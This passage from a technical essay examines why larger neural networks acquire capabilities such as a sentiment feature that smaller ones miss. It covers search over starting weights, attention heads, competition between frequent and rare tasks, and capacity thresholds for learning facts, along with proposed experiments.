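The gain from 500 to 4,000 neurons is smaller still. The best start improves by 16%, which divides the number of examples needed by 1.3 for $k = 3$ and by 1.8 for $k = 4$. If each neuron in the larger network also has eight times as many independent inputs, that network still needs about 48 times as many examples as the smaller one for $k = 3$ and 290 times as many for $k = 4$. Luckier starting weights alone are therefore a weak explanation for why only the larger review network had a sentiment cell.

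Experiments also show diminishing returns from widening a network. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity with new examples at every step. With 40 switches, three of which mattered, training time leveled off as the networks became wider.

Barak and colleagues also found that training doesn't work like random guessing. If it did, a few runs would succeed almost immediately, but none of the million runs did. Training time depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. They concluded that the gradient contains a weak signal about the right switches from the beginning, and that training gradually amplifies it.

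Arnaboldi and colleagues calculated that even an infinitely wide network reduces the number of examples needed to learn the square of a feature's value by only a factor of six compared with a single neuron. The reduction is smaller if the answers contain noise.

Edelman and colleagues found larger benefits from width even with ordinary starting weights, but their networks reused a limited set of examples. When data is limited, a neuron with slightly better starting weights may succeed where the others don't have enough data to. If new data keeps arriving, a neuron with worse starting weights can still succeed later, so width mostly saves time. The review network was probably closer to this second case, because it trained on about 33 billion characters.

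### When a few extra neurons open a way out

Extra neurons can also help by removing places where training gets stuck. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) describes experiments in which one network was trained to imitate another. When the two had the same number of neurons, gradient descent often got stuck in a poor local minimum, and this became more likely as both networks grew. Giving the imitating network one extra neuron made such minima much rarer. With two extra neurons, the researchers found none at the sizes they tried, up to 20 neurons.

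*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains how adding a few neurons turns certain symmetric minima into saddle points. The added neurons create new directions in which the loss falls, so training can leave these points. Without the extra neurons, the network can still represent a perfect solution, but training may not be able to reach it.

More neurons can also slow training down. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) studied networks trained to imitate a single neuron. The error falls exponentially with training time $T$ if the network has one neuron, but only as $T^{-3}$ if it has two or more. At that slower rate, making the error a thousand times smaller takes ten times as long.

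This happens because several neurons have to add up to one target. They all turn roughly towards it early in training, but the differences between them disappear very slowly. The delay is therefore in reaching the final precision, not in finding the feature. It would matter little for a capability that needs only 90% accuracy, but it shows that extra neurons don't speed up every stage of training.

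### Why many small networks may not equal a large one

If width only provided more independent chances, many narrow networks together should find whatever one wide network finds. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, tested this with two image networks and a transformer trained to compare sentences. They trained many narrow copies of each network from different seeds, with at least as many parameters in total as the wide network, and joined the copies' final layers.

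A linear classifier trained on the joined layers did worse than one trained on the wide network's layer, and the gap grew as the copies became narrower. The joined layers could reproduce the wide network's features well when each copy was half the original width, but not when it was an eighth or a sixteenth. The narrow networks also learned some features that the wide one lacked, but adding these to the wide network did not improve its accuracy.

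Duzgun and colleagues built a small task to show how this can happen. Each input contains five signals, $s_1$ to $s_5$, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sign of

$$s_1 + s_2 + s_3 s_4 s_5.$$

A network that has learned only $s_1$ and $s_2$ can reach 75% accuracy, because these two determine the answer whenever they agree. The other three signals help only if the network has learned all of them. Networks with 100 or 250 neurons in the first layer reached about 74% on new inputs, while those with 10,000 or more reached 100%.

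A neuron in this task can learn a signal only if its starting weights make it respond to that signal, and few neurons start with such weights. Weight decay then shrinks the neuron unless the gradient keeps it active. The narrow networks kept neurons for $s_1$ and $s_2$, which are useful separately. They all lost the neurons for $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$, so joining the networks couldn't bring those signals back.

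Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a network of 100 neurons has a 10% chance of starting with a lasting neuron for any one of the three signals. It then has a 0.1% chance of starting with lasting neurons for all three, and among 300 such networks there is a 26% chance that at least one has all three. A single network with the same 30,000 neurons in total would almost certainly have all three.

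If a capability requires several features that are useful only together, a small network may have room for all of them and still fail to learn the capability in any practical number of training runs. This weakens the rule of trying 14 seeds before looking for an internal cause.

### Attention heads as separate searches

In transformers, each attention head can search for a useful pattern. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tested this directly by training a network with eight heads in its second layer, then repeating the training from the same starting weights with only one of those heads switched on at a time. Each head learned to copy almost perfectly by itself, so one was enough for the task, but the network learned faster with all eight.

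The head that learned fastest when trained alone also became the strongest in the full network, but the other heads did not follow the same order. The head that was third slowest when trained alone was the second to learn in the full network, possibly because the first head helped it.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in language models trained on ordinary text. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. The four tasks were to finish repeating a sequence (such as the numbers from 1 to 9), complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two named people a sentence would mention next.

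Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the sequence, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. In the plotted runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain this jump, because probability is continuous.

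The jump coincided with a change in the heads' attention patterns. To test whether this change was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues transferred the patterns from the first saved copy that could do the task into the copy saved just before it. They tested each head separately, then transferred the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together. This produced most of the missing performance, and transferring the patterns of fewer heads produced less.

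The earlier copy could therefore already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. But saved copies were usually only 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000, so attention may have been just the last missing part. The researchers also chose the heads using the same example they then measured the improvement on. This choice was not purely accidental, because in the 410-million-parameter models the best heads for different examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets.

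### Tasks with a known pattern

No single attention pattern is correct for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also made two artificial tasks in which the correct pattern is known. In one, a transformer reads 16 random bits and produces 16 new ones, each the parity of three of the original bits, so it has to solve 16 separate sparse parity problems.

The loss fell in sudden drops as the network learned one output bit after another. In the drop examined most closely, two heads together learned which input bits to attend to. Networks trained with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders.

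The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the input bits, which is also when there are the most combinations to search. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With eight, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised every head's attention scores at the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

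In the other task, the color of each cell in a new row depends on three neighboring cells in the previous row. This pattern is simple, but it becomes harder to find as the rows get longer. No network made progress in 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells, but with the hint, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

More heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Adding heads normally widens the network too, so Baherwani and colleagues also tested different numbers of heads with the total width fixed at 128. With 128 one-dimensional heads, the network learned the parity task quickly. It learned the colored-cell task more slowly than networks with fewer, larger heads did, probably because each head needed enough dimensions to carry information about the rule.

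This is the most direct evidence that the number of searches matters separately from how much room the network has, because the width stayed the same. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, but they did not test whether the heads help one another.

Making a network larger by adding layers could hurt learning. A one-layer network reliably learned the three-bit parity task, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. However, more layers helped on the task of colored cells with many possible rules.

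The Pythia results are harder to interpret because larger models have more and wider layers as well as more heads. They also cover only simple capabilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The artificial tasks use patterns that depend only on position, while many patterns in language depend on the words. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that some small models lacked the tested capabilities because training hadn't found the right attention patterns.

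### Telling a failed search from a lack of room

The simplest way to test whether the search is the cause is to train the small network from more random seeds. If a run learns sentiment and predicts text as well as the others, that suggests the search caused the other runs to fail. If every run fails, the search may still be the cause, particularly if sentiment depends on several features that help only in combination.

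The next test is to train for longer, ideally with several seeds and several times the original number of steps. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret, because a plateau can last longer than any practical training run.

A hint makes the search easier without adding neurons. In the review network, we could add a small term to the loss that rewards one cell for tracking sentiment. After the first few percent of training, we would remove the term and let the network train as usual. If we kept it throughout, we would only show that the network can represent sentiment while it is rewarded for doing so.

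One way to put the feature in a small network's starting weights is to train the network on labelled reviews first. Another is to reuse some of the large network's starting weights. We would take the large network's sentiment cell and the 499 cells most strongly connected to it, reset them to their original starting weights, and train them as a 500-cell network. As a control, we would do the same with 500 randomly chosen cells. If only the first network learns sentiment, then 500 cells are enough to represent it, but a network that small usually starts with weights from which training doesn't find it.

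To see how good a start the search needs, we could also repeat the warm start at several strengths, such as starting overlaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test on the 500-cell network | If the search failed | If there is too little room |
|---|---|---|
| More seeds | A few runs may learn sentiment | No run learns it without predicting other text worse |
| Longer training | Sentiment may appear suddenly | The loss levels off without it |
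| Temporary hint | Sentiment remains after the hint ends | Sentiment fades, or other features get worse |
| Planted start | Sentiment grows once the starting overlap is large enough | Sentiment fades even from a strong start |

For the last two tests, we also need to measure the loss on all text. If the planted sentiment feature remains but the network predicts other things worse, the feature has probably taken room from other features. If it fades, the result is harder to interpret, because training on more common patterns can erase a planted feature even when the network has room for it.

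## Whether frequent tasks push out rare ones

A network can learn a feature and then lose it, because training on other text keeps changing the same weights. Huang and colleagues make this central to their explanation of why larger networks learn more. In their view, tasks compete for neurons. A small network uses its neurons for the tasks that lower the loss most, which are usually the frequent ones, while a larger network has neurons left for rare tasks. This explanation is needed only if training the small network longer wouldn't have closed the gap, so we should check that first.

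### Undertrained or too small

Huang and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing the loss the small network would reach with unlimited data to the loss the large network reached. If the first loss is lower, the small network was undertrained and could have caught up with more data. If that loss is higher, no amount of the same data would be enough.

Nobody can train on unlimited data, so the comparison relies on a formula fitted to many finished training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted this one to results from DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

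$$L \approx 1.817 + 482\,N^{-0.348} + 2085\,D^{-0.366}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With unlimited data the last term disappears, so a network with 1 billion parameters can get no lower than 2.17. The formula gives these losses for larger networks trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

| Larger network | Its loss | Could 1 billion parameters match it? |
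|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2.30 | Yes, with about 350 billion tokens |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.17 | About break-even, with unlimited data |
| 10 billion parameters | 2.13 | No |

The break-even ratio of seven is uncertain. Huang and colleagues quote exponents of 0.46 and 0.51 for the same study, well above the 0.35 and 0.37 in this formula. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that such formulas overestimate how much very long training lowers the loss. The small network's limit is therefore probably higher than 2.17, which would put the break-even ratio below seven. Huang and colleagues also note that power laws need not hold indefinitely, and use the power-law argument only to motivate their experiments.

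The larger review network has about 64 times as many parameters as the smaller one. If the formula applied to LSTMs that read characters, the small network would be too small to match the larger one's total loss. But even then, we couldn't tell from the gap in loss whether sentiment was part of what the small network had missed.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

Huang and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of random numbers and belongs to one of several tasks. The correct answer depends on the input's values along certain directions, which are the task's features. A feature's strength is how much the squared error on its task falls when the network represents that feature. All the features are at right angles to one another. The network has a shared layer of width $N$ and separate output weights for each task.

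If task $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$ and its $j$-th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, the utility of that feature is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}.$$

The network's loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it leaves out, so the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has a single feature of strength 1. The table ranks the features by utility, then repeats the ranking with the rare task at 12%:

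| Rank | Rare task at 5% | Utility | Rare task at 12% | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, strength 1 | 0.950 | Common, strength 1 | 0.880 |
| 2 | Common, strength 1/4 | 0.238 | Common, strength 1/4 | 0.220 |
| 3 | Common, strength 1/9 | 0.106 | **Rare** | 0.120 |
| 4 | Common, strength 1/16 | 0.059 | Common, strength 1/9 | 0.098 |
| 5 | **Rare** | 0.050 | Common, strength 1/16 | 0.055 |

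At 5%, the rare feature ranks fifth, so the network needs a width of 5 to learn it. A network of width 4 removes 87% of the error on the common task and none on the rare one, although a single neuron could do the rare task if that were the only task. At 12%, the rare feature ranks third, and a width of 3 is enough.

In general, a rare task with frequency $q$ needs a width of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, rounded up. That is 10 for a task that makes up 1% of the data and 100 for one that makes up 0.01%. A complex task also needs more width. If the rare task at 5% had four features of strength 1/4 instead of one of strength 1, each would have a utility of 0.0125, and the network would need a width of 9 to learn the first and 12 to learn all four.

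In experiments with 32 tasks, this ranking predicted the loss on each task well. When every task had just one feature, a network of width $N$ learned almost exactly the $N$ most frequent tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained networks of six widths for a million steps, ten times longer than usual. Even then, the error on tasks that ranked too low for a network's width stayed close to the error from always giving the average answer. When tasks differed in complexity, a simple rare task could come before a complex frequent one, as the ranking predicts.

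The ranking also fits Sutskever's order of learning, since spaces and capital letters help predict far more characters than sentiment does. However, the shared layer only computes weighted sums, so it gains nothing from letting directions overlap, whereas a real network can represent more features than it has neurons. Utility may still determine which features it represents, but the cutoff doesn't have to be at rank $N$. This limit also has a different cause from the critical width set by crosstalk.

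### An older theory of learning by frequency

The idea that networks learn skills in order of frequency goes back at least to *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that knowledge comes in separate pieces, each of which a network either has or lacks. If every piece takes the same number of parameters, a network twice as large learns twice as many pieces, starting with the most useful. The paper assumed that the $k$-th piece helps on a share of the data proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, so the loss that remains after $n$ pieces is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The total loss therefore falls smoothly as networks grow, even though each piece appears suddenly.

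They tested this on 500 versions of the problem with three switches and a light bulb. The most frequent version appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Among networks with 10 to 500 neurons, wider ones learned more versions, roughly in order of frequency. For each version there was an approximate size below which networks didn't learn it.

The evidence from language models was weaker. Predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes, but under the simplest version of the theory they would improve in a single jump. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They also suspected that some skills depend on others, which would change the order in which a network learns them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes later work on such dependencies, including evidence that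 language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

The theory also assumed that a skill half as frequent takes twice as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption makes sense only for plain gradient descent. The review network used Adam, so its learning times may not follow that rule. The ranking by utility doesn't depend on learning times, because it describes the best solution a network of a given width can reach.

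### How a network learns and forgets

Huang and colleagues also looked at how training reaches that solution. Suppose a layer has learned only the common task, and an example of the rare task turns its weakest common feature by an angle $\theta$ towards the rare one. The total loss then changes by

$$(\mu_N - \pi_r\lambda_r)\,\sin^2\theta,$$

where $\mu_N$ is the utility of the weakest common feature in the layer and $\pi_r\lambda_r$ is the utility of the rare one. In the example with the rare task at 5%, the bracket is 0.059 − 0.050 at width 4. The loss rises, so further training turns the feature back. At width 5 it is 0.038 − 0.050, so the loss falls and training continues towards the rare feature.

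The common task changes the weights only through the errors the network still makes on it. If $\delta$ is the part of the loss that the common task still contributes, the task's gradient is at most $2\sqrt{\mu_1\delta}$, where $\mu_1$ is the highest common utility. This limit is 0.89 at width 4 and 0.19 at width 100. Once a wide network has nearly mastered the common task, updates for that task are small, and the network keeps most of what it has learned about the rare task until the next example of the rare task.

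A layer with one neuron shows how fast a narrow network can forget. Suppose the common and rare tasks each have one feature, and the neuron's weight vector is at a small angle from the common feature. With a step size of 0.01, each common example multiplies this angle by 0.98, so 82% of the angle is left after 10 common examples, 13% after 100, and almost none after 1,000. With two neurons, each can specialize in one task, and the network keeps the rare feature.

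In this one-neuron model, each rare example multiplies a small angle by 1.02. The order of the multiplications doesn't affect the result, so the neuron ends up at the same angle whether the rare examples come one at a time or in groups. The model therefore shows forgetting but doesn't predict that longer gaps between rare examples make learning worse.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of gaps by withholding the rare task for 64 to 1,280 steps and then putting all the missed examples into one batch. The rare task still made up about 0.06% of all examples. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each such batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of it and added to it each time. With longer gaps, networks of every width had learned less of the rare task by the end, but the effect was much stronger in narrow ones. Performance on the frequent tasks hardly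 changed.

Wide layers also capture more of any task by chance. For example, a random layer of width 256 captures a quarter of the signal in this 1,024-dimensional input. The researchers corrected for this, so chance alone doesn't explain the wide networks' advantage.

In a version where the rarest task was also the most complex, networks of medium width learned it only when the gaps were short. These networks had enough neurons for the task, so their failure with long gaps must come from forgetting during training. In the narrowest networks, forgetting can't be separated from a shortage of neurons, because the best solution at that width leaves out the rare task anyway.

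The experiment may exaggerate forgetting because longer gaps also grouped the rare examples into fewer training steps. With 512 examples per batch, a gap of 64 steps puts about 20 rare examples into one batch, and a gap of 1,280 steps puts in about 393. Because the researchers used a variant of Adam and capped the length of the gradient, the network may learn less from one step on 393 rare examples than from 20 steps on about 20 each. The fading between batches with rare examples is more direct evidence of forgetting than the final scores.

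### A rare task inside ordinary text

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The five sizes ranged from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters and differed mainly in width, from 64 to 4,096. All had 16 layers except the smallest, which had eight.

The researchers invented two tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain, so that they could control how often each appeared. They chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a number from 0 to 99. The models never saw these numbers. In the comparison task, two of the tokens are followed by a token that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. For example, "address analyze pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze". In modular addition, the third token is the one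 whose number equals the sum of the first two numbers, with 100 wrapping round to 0.

Each task has 10,000 questions. The researchers put half of them into the training text and kept the rest for testing, so a model that only memorized answers would fail the test. Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 questions per batch to one every ten batches. At one question per batch, each training question appears about ten times in a full run of 50,000 batches.

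Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*, charts of these results show successful learning almost exclusively in the larger models at higher frequencies. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough went from memorizing training questions to answering new ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorizing can be a step towards learning a rule, because a network has to retain examples long enough for their common pattern to build up.

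How much size mattered depended on the task's frequency. With 10 to 100 comparison questions per batch, larger models learned faster, but models with equal loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size. With one question per batch, the smaller models improved along with the larger ones at first, then stopped improving on the task one after another. The larger models were then better at the task than smaller models with the same loss on ordinary text. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but this may not hold for rare tasks.

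The smaller models had plenty of ordinary text. The second-smallest trained on 210 billion tokens, more than 7,000 per parameter. But models of all five sizes started with the same step size, which may have suited some better than others.

Huang and colleagues repeated the gap test by inserting $n$ comparison questions every $n$ batches, with $n$ from 1 to 100. Small gaps made almost no difference, and large ones raised the loss on the task.

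### What the models contained

The researchers also looked for the features a model needs for each task. For the comparison task, they found a single direction near the start of a trained model that put the 100 tokens in order. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another question, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time, so the model used this feature to produce its answers.

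For modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, the researchers looked for wave patterns in the activity, since networks can do this addition by representing numbers as positions on circles. They counted a wave as present if it explained more than twice as much variation as it would if all possible waves contributed equally. Larger models, and models that saw the tasks more often, developed these features sooner and more fully. Models with more of the features also did better on new questions.

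The last measurement concerned gradients. The researchers inserted 100 comparison questions every 100 batches and computed the gradient that would best improve the task. They then measured its overlap with the gradient from each batch, using the neurons most involved in the task:

| Model | Overlap of the whole batch's gradient, when the batch contains the task | Overlap of the gradient from ordinary text |
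|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | Varies widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

Ordinary text barely pushed the larger model's weights either way along the task's direction. It pushed the smaller model's weights back and forth, as hard as the task itself pushed the larger model's. Huang and colleagues attribute this to random collisions between gradients, which should be more common in a narrow network. The smaller model has a width of 192 and the larger one 2,048, so if the researchers used the same number of neurons from each, random gradients would overlap about 3.3 times as much in the smaller model. The measured variation was about 4.5 times as large in the smaller model as in the larger one.

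The average overlap of 0.10 doesn't show forgetting, though, because a positive overlap means that the update from ordinary text would also slightly improve the task. Ordinary text can undo the learning only when the overlap is negative. Some overlaps are probably negative, given the variation around the average, but the loss on the task is better evidence. It shows that larger models kept more of what they had learned between insertions.

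Huang and colleagues did not test models larger than these or train any for much longer than usual. They chose frequencies similar to those of natural tasks, so extremely rare tasks may behave differently. In the language models, they varied task frequency but not complexity, because complexity is hard to define for natural tasks.

### When many facts cross the threshold together

In the experiments with many tasks, as networks got wider, they learned a few more tasks at a time. But if thousands of facts all have the same frequency, a slightly larger network may learn most of them at once. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up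 to a certain model size, then rose quickly to more than 60%. When biographies made up a larger share of the text, the jump came at a smaller model size.

Increasing the share of biographies in the training text had a similar effect at a fixed model size. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, but steadily more above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. These jumps also appeared in the loss, so scoring by exact match didn't cause them.

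Longer training barely helped. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 20% of them from biographies. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy was still near zero. The model should have had enough storage for the biographies, which contain about 15 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could hold about 140 million.

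Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the text, $p$ the frequency of each fact within them, and $M$ the network's capacity in bits. Suppose the loss on web text falls towards its minimum as $A/M^{\alpha}$. One more bit of capacity is then worth more when spent on a biography if

$$r\,p > (1-r)\,\frac{A\,\alpha}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

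In a small network, each bit is more useful for storing web text than biographies, so the best network stores no biographies. As the network grows, the benefit of using another bit for web text (the right side) falls. Once it drops below the benefit of using that bit for biographies (the left side), the best network uses its next bits for biographies until it has stored them all. At 2 bits per parameter, this takes about 7.5 million more parameters, so accuracy on the biographies can rise from near zero to near perfect between two neighboring model sizes.

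The same argument predicts how often a fact must appear for a network to learn it:

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

In another experiment, with biographies of different frequencies, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. An exponent of 1.15 means that a network ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a similar pattern in three families of published models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common a fact was.

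This is the same principle as the ranking by utility, but it doesn't involve forgetting. The failure after 3,000 repetitions could occur because the network keeps overwriting biographies or because it never gives them any capacity. Gu and colleagues measured what the networks had learned, but not what happened between one appearance of a biography and the next, so their results are strong evidence for competition and weaker evidence for gradient interference.

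Real knowledge is more varied, so the change with size should be more gradual. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked language models to list academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in the size of Llama models. Across all the models, it rose by about 0.08 for every tenfold increase in publications.

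These results extend the joint effect of size and frequency to models far larger than the OLMo models, but they don't identify the mechanism. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula motivated by crosstalk but did not derive it from crosstalk, and competition for capacity would also favor common topics. The number of publications is also a rough measure of frequency, because a topic with more publications gives a network more separate references to learn.

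### Raising the frequency while keeping the size

If a small network fails to learn a task because other tasks have higher utility, it should learn the task when the task becomes more frequent. Huang and colleagues suggest that increasing the task's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the network. In the two-task example, a network of width 3 learns the rare feature once the rare task makes up more than 10% of the data. Doubling the task's frequency from 5% to 10% does almost as much as widening the network from 3 neurons to 5.

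Gu and colleagues found two ways to raise the frequency of each fact without increasing the share of biographies in the text. One was to discard some of the biographies, so that the model saw the others more often. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies, but it reached 23.5% accuracy when they kept a quarter of the set and 37.5% when they kept half. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell to near zero.

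The other way was to add short versions of the facts to a set of real Wikipedia biographies. When these versions came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about three times as often, and the model learned about 20 times as many facts. A threshold explains why a small change in frequency can have such a large effect.

The remedy worsens performance on other tasks. In the two-task example, a network of width 3 that learns the rare feature loses its third common feature, so the remaining error on the common task rises from 17% to 24%. When Gu and colleagues raised the biographies' share to 30% without discarding any, the 410-million-parameter model's average accuracy on general tests fell by 2.1 percentage points.

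More frequent examples also speed up the search for a feature, so success at a higher frequency doesn't prove that competition was the cause. To separate the two, we can train three small networks of the same size:

| Share of text that depends on the task | Length of training | Examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Three times normal | Normal | Three times as many |
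| Normal | Three times normal | Three times as many |

If only the second network learns the task, competition is the likely cause, because the third saw just as many examples. But the third may have failed because it needed even longer training, since Gu and colleagues found that training times grew exponentially or faster as the biographies' share of the training data fell. If the second and third both learn the task, the first was undertrained. Each setup should be run with several seeds.

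For the 500-cell review network, we could raise the utility of sentiment by giving errors more weight at points where sentiment helps prediction, such as after "it arrived and I". Changing frequency alone would be a mistake because most reviews already express an opinion, but predicting most characters doesn't depend on it. We would also have to measure the loss on all other text to see how much worse the network's predictions become there.

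A modest increase in frequency may not be enough. The exponent that Gu and colleagues measured implies that a fact must be about 120 times as frequent for a network with one sixty-fourth of the parameters to learn it. They measured it in transformers learning biographies, so the figure is only a rough guide for an LSTM learning sentiment. It applies to a feature that the large network can barely learn, and a more useful feature would need a smaller increase.

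Long gaps between examples probably don't explain why the small network lacks a sentiment feature. Each update of the large review network used 128 stretches of text, so almost every update probably contained opinions. If the small network was trained in a similar way, it had little time to forget sentiment between examples. It could still have used its cells for more useful features.

If a sentiment direction planted in the small network fades, continuing to train on some sentiment examples can help show why. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) trained language models on a new task together with text the models had generated. This nearly eliminated forgetting in models with capacity to spare, but models close to their limit still lost old knowledge as they learned the new task. For the review network, we could plant the direction and then continue normal training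 with a few labelled reviews added to every batch. If sentiment then lasts and the loss on other text is no higher than in ordinary runs, the network had room for it and ordinary training was erasing it. If the loss on other text rises, sentiment is probably taking capacity from other features.
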